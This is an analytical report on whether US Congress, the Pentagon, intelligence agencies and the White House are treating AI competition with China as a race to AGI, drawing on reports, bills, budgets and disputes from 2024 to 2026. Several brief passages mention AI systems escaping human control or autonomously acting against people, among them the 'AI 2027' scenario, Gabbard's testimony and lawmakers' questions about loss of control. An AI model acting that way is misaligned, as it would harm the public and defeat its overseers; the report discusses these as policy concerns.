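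### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress every year on what trade with China means for national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. In November 2024 it made 32 recommendations. The first, according to MeriTalk, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and authority for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the Pentagon give the project its highest priority rating, DX, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of all lower-rated ones. Either step would have required a sacrifice, since the first would have used public money and the second would have delayed other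 customers' orders.

The Review Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part describes AGI, but the second describes superintelligence. A programme with this definition would have no clear endpoint, because the definition does not specify which of the two to build.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, and later became an under secretary of state. For Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of Helberg's claim in the 793-page report. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. In Hyperdimensional's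 *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the White House's AI plan, also thought the recommendation had little to do with the rest of the report.

The Review Commission did have evidence of other kinds of competition. It described the United States and China as "neck and neck" in important technologies, with each leading in some, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. It also reported that China published more AI research articles and planned to use AI to exploit weaknesses in the American armed forces. These findings are reasonable evidence of a military race, but they do not show that China's leaders wanted AGI.

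Lovely asked why, if anyone had solid evidence that China was racing, a report of that length did not include it. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, and his question leaves that open, but it seems to me a strong objection to the recommendation. The technical mistakes he listed matter less. The report mentions a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a model, but people can make such mistakes and still be right about China.

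He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

Lovely reprinted a comment in which Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, relayed the impressions of Steve Hsu, a physicist who had recently met investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu had long argued that China would overtake the West in science, yet he found no interest there in an AI arms race. The people he met expected to copy whatever the Americans invented and sell it more cheaply. This is second-hand evidence from a limited number of conversations, and it predates DeepSeek's success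 in January 2025.

Gwern also asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could sabotage Chinese projects, threaten to bomb them, sell China a licence or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern doubted that supporters of a race had decided. Unless they were willing to use the year to stop China from catching up, the lead would not give the United States the decisive strategic advantage that is supposed to justify the race.

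Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February. He said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. This argument avoids Lovely's objection because it does not depend on China's government having decided to race. But "everyone" includes American companies that were already trying to build AGI with private money, and Kuiken did not want to replace them. He said the government would work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Review Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. The arrangement he described would involve much less secrecy and central control than the Manhattan Project.

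A year later, in its November 2025 report, the Review Commission proposed a national effort on quantum computing, with a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, substantial funding, and targets in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commission on China Calls for ‘Quantum First’ National Goal by 2030* (2025). The report argued that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Because the Commission describes winning in quantum technology in much the same terms as winning in AGI, its language is weaker evidence that it sees AGI as a unique prize.

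### The Pentagon's AGI committee

The idea of a large government project had some support in Congress, but Congress chose something much smaller. Foreign Policy reported that Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for a Manhattan Project-like effort on AI in a speech about competition with China.

In July 2025 Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced a bill for a steering committee on AGI at the Pentagon. Congress included a revised version in its annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The differences between Rounds (2025), in *S. 2604*, and the final text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), show how the proposal changed:

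| | Rounds's bill | Defence act |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Able to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Rival countries | Assess their path "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Assess their uses of AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
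| The Pentagon's own use | Strategy for adopting AGI | Strategy for "risk-informed" adoption and oversight, including ways for people to override AI |
| Money | Identify the resources required, with options such as loans and purchase commitments | Estimate "broad resource requirements" |

Rounds's wording assumed that America's rivals were trying to build AGI, while the act leaves the committee to find out whether they are. He also mentioned loans and purchase commitments, which the act does not. Governments use these tools to get companies to build things faster than they otherwise would, so this was the closest either text came to the Review Commission's plan.

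The committee is senior enough to matter, since the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it and the deputy heads of the armed services are members (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). But the act provides no staff or money for it and requires only quarterly meetings. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The act required the Pentagon to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it had done so, although the law did not require an announcement. They add that the Pentagon has used some similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, while others have mainly served to show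 Congress that something was happening.

Other parts of the act suggest a similar lack of hurry about AGI. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to get the armed forces using AI faster. Another team must develop a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, but it has until January 2028 to assess the major systems. One provision does look like an early step towards secrecy. It requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, Lawfare reports.

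Some members want the Pentagon to go further. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, sent the defence secretary questions for the committee (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and whether this could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other". He also asked whether China's leaders were aiming for this, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese project from signs such as power use, cooling and chip shipments.

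These questions follow the reasoning behind a race to AGI step by step, so Banks clearly takes it seriously. He wanted to beat China, but sixteen months after Helberg had said that China was racing, he still did not know whether its leaders had that aim and was asking for evidence.

In June 2026 a Republican congressman revived the idea of a government project in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). The amendment proposed that the Pentagon "assess the value" of its own centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI, including the project's size, location, staff, chain of command and protection against Chinese spies. The Pentagon would also run war games about AGI, monitor China's progress towards it and consider secrecy rules based on those for nuclear weapons. This is the most detailed plan of its kind, and it shows that at least one member was thinking about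 what a state-run race would involve. However, Harrigan proposed only a study of whether to build AGI, whereas the Review Commission had asked for the money to build it.

### What members mean by the race

Members of Congress mention a race with China far more often than they mention AGI. On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". The committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, compared AI to the early internet and argued for light regulation. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. White House advisers were also describing a race for adoption at the time.

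The House committee on competition with China discussed AGI more directly on 25 June 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act" to make sure AGI was aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of its AI and create an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. Both treated AGI as a danger that could come from either side, so the number of members who talk about AGI would be a poor measure of how many want to race to it.

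A Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance", was mostly about wealth and power. Tim Scott, the chairman, said the country could not let China gain a technological edge. Banks said the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy and "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Two weeks later, Banks told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that the race was moral as well as economic and military. At the same event, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said AI could create "superpowers" and compared it to the spider that bit Spider-Man (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*).

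None of these remarks refers to AGI, although Banks had asked the Pentagon about self-improving AI and a permanent lead only three months earlier. He may have thought an audience would care more about jobs and the armed forces, or he may believe that all of these contests are real. A politician who talks in public about economic leadership may therefore also be worried about AGI.

Members of Congress have also used the race to argue for deregulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so most senators evidently did not think the country needed the ban to win the race.

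### The frontier AI proposals of December 2026

By December 2026 Congress also had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would slow companies down:

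- The FRONTIER Act, which the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

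The last of these powers is almost the opposite of what the Review Commission wanted. If the government used it on American companies alone, Chinese companies could keep improving their models while American ones waited. The MONITOR Act raises a smaller version of the same problem, because it would delay a model's release but not necessarily the research behind the next one.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri responds to the charge that such rules help China. He argues that companies cannot gain a lasting lead by moving faster, because rivals catch up too quickly. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears within months, the United States loses little by spending some of that time on tests.

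This argument works well against someone who fears losing customers, but less well against someone who expects AI to take over AI research and make a small lead permanent. Past gaps between models cannot show whether that will happen, because people still did most of the research then. Abiri's stronger argument against this second view is that a country that wins by cutting safety precautions may deploy an AGI it cannot control.

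The proposals are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole believes. Introducing a bill takes a member little effort, and the White House is unlikely to support these. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with companies over regulating them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until the middle of 2028.

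## US defence and intelligence agencies

The defence and intelligence agencies are better placed than Congress to know whether China is racing to AGI, and they would be among the first to use a very powerful AI. Most of what they have said publicly about AI since 2024 is in four documents: the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024); the strategy that the Department of War adopted in January 2026; the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies; and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the 2024 memorandum.

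| Document | AGI or superintelligence | China | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, October 2024 | Not mentioned | Not named; "competitors" are trying to catch up | Test frontier models, protect them from spies, attract foreign experts |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Not mentioned | Not named; the US leads its "adversaries" | Put the newest models into service, waive rules that slow this down |
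| Threat assessment, March 2026 | Not mentioned in the section on AI | The "most capable competitor", aiming to lead by 2030 | None |
| Memorandum, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Not named; "competitors" use military AI with little oversight | Buy from several companies, protect models, plan for more compute |

Three of the four documents never name China, though officials plainly had it in mind when they wrote about competitors and adversaries. The absence of the term AGI is therefore weak evidence of what officials believe, and their orders are better evidence.

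### The two presidential memoranda

President Biden signed the first memorandum on 24 October 2024. It is mainly about frontier models, which he expected to become more powerful and general. He warned that competitors might soon spend more on research than American developers could without government help. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* interprets the memorandum as reflecting a desire to cement the American lead in frontier AI and a fear of strategic surprise.

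Several of Biden's orders would make sense in a race to AGI:

- The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. It would check whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models that could.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was to develop classified tests of how far models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear weapons.
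- The intelligence agencies were to look for foreign threats to AI developers and list the points in the supply chain that a foreign state could most plausibly disrupt.
- Three departments were to help bring AI experts into the country, which Biden made a national security priority.

Biden also treated model weights as secrets, because anyone who obtained them could recreate a model far more cheaply. The committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies was to consider whether a deal would let the investors learn how to train powerful AI.

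These orders show that the government considered frontier models a strategic asset, but Biden did not tell any agency to build one or to steer compute towards a single project. The safety institute's tests were voluntary, and one of the memorandum's three objectives was to develop international rules for AI.

President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called it outdated and said it burdened the agencies with "ideological mandates". Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, which is very close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He planned to achieve this mostly through better purchasing. The agencies had 120 days to change their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. They also had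 90 days to plan for more compute, including high-security data centres, but building these would depend on funding from Congress.

Trump kept some of Biden's concern about theft. He told the agencies to help willing companies vet their staff, secure their data centres and prevent distillation, and he made foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a more cautious, "custodial" approach to AI. That description fits the security measures, but most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster.

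### The Pentagon's strategy

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, used the language of a race more freely than either president. In his January 2026 strategy, he refers to "the AI arms race" and tells staff to treat obstacles as if the country were at war. The strategy set up seven projects and required the intended users of each to give a first demonstration within six months. One tests new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. A third is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and a fourth gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial models.

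Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI to do what its users intend. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Willingness to accept less safety is one sign that a state is racing, and no other American document since 2024 expresses it so openly.

Hegseth described a military race. He measured progress by how quickly units received AI and how much they used it, and expected private companies to supply the models. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) likewise describes the Department of War's strategy as treating adoption as a race, which will be won by the side that learns and fields AI fastest. Hegseth also believed that the United States was ahead. The department's *War Department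 Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promised to "extend our lead in military AI deployment".

### What the Pentagon's AI budgets count

The Pentagon's budget requests for AI seem to have grown enormously, but the largest figures are mostly for drones. It asked for between $800 million and $950 million a year for AI in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, and $1.8 billion for each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. These totals covered unclassified programmes that the Pentagon labelled as AI, and are probably too low because AI is often a small part of a larger weapons programme. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2022 that the Pentagon's first inventory of AI projects, which listed 685, left out classified projects and those paid for from operating budgets.

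For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion under a new heading, autonomy and autonomous systems:

| Item | Request for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion |
| Ships and boats without crews | $1.7 billion |
| Software to make systems work together | $1.2 billion |
| Underwater drones | $734 million |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million |
| AI and automation technology | $200 million |

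Aerial drones account for 70% of the $13.4 billion total and AI technology itself for 1.5%. Many of the drones use some AI, but a large part of their cost is airframes, engines and sensors. The total is about seven times the previous year's $1.8 billion mainly because the Pentagon changed what it counted.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included about $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $225 million the year before. Nearly all of the money depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill. Spending this much would be good evidence that the Pentagon believes it is in a military race for autonomous weapons. It would be much weaker evidence of a belief in a race for AGI, because a country can build large numbers of cheap drones with AI far less capable than today's frontier models.

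The Pentagon's direct purchases of frontier AI have been small. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million was a tiny fraction of what the companies and their partners were spending on data centres, and the contracts paid for using models rather than building more capable ones.

### What the intelligence agencies expect of China

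ODNI's annual threat assessment is the closest the intelligence agencies come to publicly judging China's intentions, and AI has become more prominent in it each year. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2024 edition described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and raised concerns about fake content, surveillance and the possibility of new chemical weapons.

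A year later, ODNI (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It said China was pursuing uses ranging from smart cities and health care to mass surveillance and "intelligent weapons". It also said the Chinese armed forces would probably use language models to create fake news and support cyberattacks. The 2026 edition repeats that China wants to lead by 2030 and says it is driving adoption "at scale", at home and abroad, using its large talent pool, extensive data and government money.

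Both editions describe a race to adopt AI, including for military use. China's government itself published the 2030 target in 2017. Neither edition's discussion of Chinese AI says that China is trying to build AGI.

The agencies judge Chinese intentions on other subjects. In 2026 they wrote that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". They offered no similar judgement on whether those leaders want AGI, although a commission advising Congress had declared AGI a national priority sixteen months earlier. The agencies also used stronger language about quantum computers, which they said would give the first countries to develop them "an extraordinary technological advantage". They wrote only of a "first-mover advantage" for AI. This wording suggests that they do not expect AGI to settle the contest between the United States and China.

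One reason for caution is that the assessment focuses on threats in the coming year, so an analyst who expected China to reach AGI in 2030 might leave that forecast out.

The intelligence agencies also worry about AI itself. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. She said that humans had to stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She did not mention China's goal for 2030, but did the next day in her statement to the House committee. The difference probably means little, since the written assessment contained the goal.

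### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was one of the first frontier models on the government's classified networks, where the military used it partly through the software company Palantir. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth's strategy required the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" by July 2026, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions.

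In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. As an alternative, it threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

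On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's compute and own shares in it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The next day the United States went to war with Iran, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the military was still using Claude in the campaign.

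The Pentagon retreated within about a week. Its formal notice covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon work, so contractors could keep using it for other business. An internal memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products but allowed exemptions for critical missions that had no alternative. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the main measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while the case continued.

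Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's demand for control into a general policy. Agencies must make sure no company can switch off, weaken or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed.

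The dispute shows that the Pentagon sees frontier models as an essential military supply and wants the same control over them as it has over ammunition. The dispute is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI, because a government in such a race would try to keep all of its leading developers working for it and would be unlikely to damage one of them over two uses that the Pentagon said it was not planning. Hegseth may have thought he could do without Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI were willing to replace it. If so, he regarded the leading models as roughly interchangeable, whereas the case for racing to AGI depends on small differences between developers becoming decisive. He may also simply have wanted to make an example of a company whose politics he disliked.

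### The distillation advisory

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer does not get the stronger model's weights and still needs compute, but it saves much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Trump's June memorandum had given the agencies until early October to begin working with AI companies against distillation, so the advisory was probably part of that work.

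Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

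All of these sources have an interest in the answer. An American official who blames copying does not have to admit that export controls have failed to hold back Chinese research. People close to the Chinese companies would rather credit their engineers. The lower estimate seems more likely, because distillation does not supply the chips, basic training or engineering that a competitive model needs.

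The disagreement matters for a race to AGI. If distillation explains most of China's progress, Chinese companies depend on American models and will struggle to overtake them, but an American lead will be short-lived as long as American companies sell access to their best models. If distillation explains only a little of that progress, stopping it will not slow China much.

The advisory shows that the agencies regard copying a frontier model as a national security matter, not just a breach of a company's terms. It is weak evidence of how much they value the models, because the government gives up little by publishing an accusation, and doing so also helps American companies against cheaper competitors. A government that was sure these models would decide a contest with China could have restricted public access to them, though the companies would have lost a great deal of revenue.

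### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the NSA reportedly went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research into weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The companies had used their models to find such weaknesses and had told the government. The NSA also asked them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

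The companies replied publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

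This episode resembles the secrecy of the nuclear arms race more than the other two do. The NSA apparently believed that frontier models could already produce knowledge too dangerous to circulate freely. The agency protects American communications, so it may have wanted time to repair systems before attackers learned of their weaknesses. It also breaks foreign codes, so it may have wanted to keep some of the weaknesses secret for its own use.

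Neither motive requires a belief in AGI. The NSA tried to restrain academic cryptographers in the late 1970s, when its director warned that their publications could harm national security, and many cryptographers later agreed to let the agency see papers before publication. In 2026 the agency was treating the findings as a strategic asset, which is different from treating the models as one. It also asked the companies when it might have tried to compel them, and they felt able to answer without agreeing to a pause.

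### Evidence that the agencies have been slow

The White House's June memorandum ordered agencies to close the "capability gap" between their own staff and the public, implying that intelligence officers and soldiers were using worse AI than ordinary customers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) linked the memorandum to a growing view inside the White House that the agencies were too slow. Writing in The New York Times in September 2026, Sanger and Volz also described the agencies as slow-moving.

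The Pentagon's own record supports this view. Hegseth complained that the department could not go on using models that were "months or years old". His plan was the department's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). It gave the armed services 30 days to hand over data catalogues that a memorandum had first required in May 2021. Congress ordered an AGI steering committee, but three months after its deadline there was no public sign that it existed.

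A government racing to AGI would want its own experts to see the best models before the public did. The Pentagon is slow to buy even ships and aircraft that it badly wants, so slowness alone doesn't prove that officials don't believe they are racing to AGI. Classified networks also cause delays, because every new model needs security checks before anyone can install it. But the agencies had called AI a priority for years, and Hegseth needed only a memo to create a board for waiving the rules. The delay suggests that until 2026 few senior officials thought a year's wait for a better model would matter much.

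### What the classified record could change

Much of the relevant evidence is secret. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex that dealt partly with adversaries' use of AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* recounts that, before Biden signed the memorandum, one of his security officials said it would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that part of it would remain classified. Hegseth's strategy also has a classified annex, and Trump ordered another for September 2026. ODNI offers policymakers more detail on its threat assessment in classified settings. The intelligence agencies publish only overall budget totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much they spend on AI.

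An annex could contain a judgement that China is secretly racing to AGI, or a plan for what the United States would do if it were. It could equally contain a judgement that China is not racing, much as secret intelligence undercut the public warnings of a missile gap. The public documents show that the agencies are openly preparing for a mainly military race, but the agencies may privately believe there is another.

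Governments can hide their beliefs more easily than large projects. A secret assessment of China's intentions could be ten pages long, but a government effort to build AGI would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, as much electricity as a city and many of the few hundred people who know how to train frontier models. Investors, electricity companies and rival developers would probably notice.

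## The White House action plan of 2025 and the AI order postponed in May 2026

On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race", a plan for American AI policy that begins by declaring that the country is in a race. Ten months later, President Trump postponed signing an order on testing new AI models because, he said, it might hinder the American lead over China. The plan is the administration's fullest account of what it is racing for. The postponed order is better evidence of whether officials believe in the race, because Trump had to weigh the race against another aim and reporters learned much about who was pressing him on each side.

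### The action plan

David Sacks, Michael Kratsios (Trump's science adviser) and Marco Rubio (the secretary of state) signed the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). They wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. In a White House press release (2025), Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" and said the plan would keep the world running on American technology.

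The three officials also compared the contest to the space race, which the AI commission of 2021 had declined to do. The commission was probably right. The space race more or less ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, but the country with the largest AI ecosystem could lose that position within a year. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objected at the time that nobody had set a goal for AI as clear as a Moon landing. AGI would be the obvious candidate, but the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

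AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 policy actions in the plan. Most of them belong to five areas:

| Area | Examples | Reasons to do it without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Automated laboratories, large scientific datasets, studies of how models work | Better science and medicine |
| Data centres | Exemptions from environmental review, federal land to build on, more power for the grid | Jobs and economic growth |
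| Exports | Packages of American chips, models and software for allies; tighter controls on chips and chipmaking parts | Revenue, for the packages; few for the controls |
| Defence | Faster adoption, priority access to compute in an emergency, data centres that can resist attacks by foreign states | Ordinary military modernisation |
| Deregulation | Repeal of federal rules that hinder AI, less AI funding for states with burdensome laws | A general dislike of regulation |

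Only a few of the plan's measures would make little sense without a rival. The plan recommends new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and tariffs on allies that sell China what the United States will not. It also tells the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects and to regularly compare how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI. Carrying out the tariff threat could also damage alliances.

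Several other recommendations would be mistakes in a race to AGI. The plan encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, including developers in China. The officials reasoned that American open models could become the standard for businesses and researchers worldwide. They also wrote that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption by large organisations, "not necessarily the availability of models", whereas someone who expected AGI to decide the contest would worry more about the models.

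The plan's case for safety testing also assumes that any American lead will be short. It treats dangers in American frontier models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". The argument for a decisive strategic advantage, however, depends on rivals being unable to catch up. The officials wanted the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems and proposed funding research into new approaches, but they described a race for adoption with a military side.

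### The orders before and after the plan

Trump had asked for the plan in an executive order of 23 January 2025, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three days earlier he had revoked President Biden's main AI order, which had required companies to give the government safety test results for their most powerful models. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

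The Republican Party's platform had promised this repeal in July 2024, on the grounds that Biden's order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That passage did not mention China, so Trump would probably have revoked the order even without talk of a race.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, looks more like something a government in a race would do. He ordered the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in a single research platform. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. Trump compared the project's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had also invoked the Manhattan Project a year earlier, when it proposed a programme to build AGI.

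The two projects have little else in common. The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials, and the order does not require anyone to build AGI. The mission concentrates only the government's own compute, which is small compared with the clusters of the leading AI companies. The order also left the funding to Congress.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The action plan had promised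 not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, and the Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws that summer.

The order's main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which Trump said might force AI models to give false answers. This is an objection to the law's politics and doesn't depend on competition with China.

### What officials thought of AGI

Some of Trump's advisers rejected the idea of a race to AGI. In the summer of 2025 Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea that AGI was imminent had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". Sacks made a similar argument in August, after OpenAI released GPT-5. He said people who feared a rapid take-off had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models were performing at about the same level.

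If Sacks was right, the first company to reach AGI would not gain a lasting advantage, and there would be much less reason to race for it. Yet according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he believes the United States is in a "potentially existential race with China" over advanced AI. The two views are compatible if he fears that the country could lose its economic and military position gradually, without a sudden leap by either side.

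Other officials, including Jacob Helberg, the former member of the Review Commission, were closer to the opposite view. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and escape human control. Douthat asked whether the government would pause development if AI became that dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

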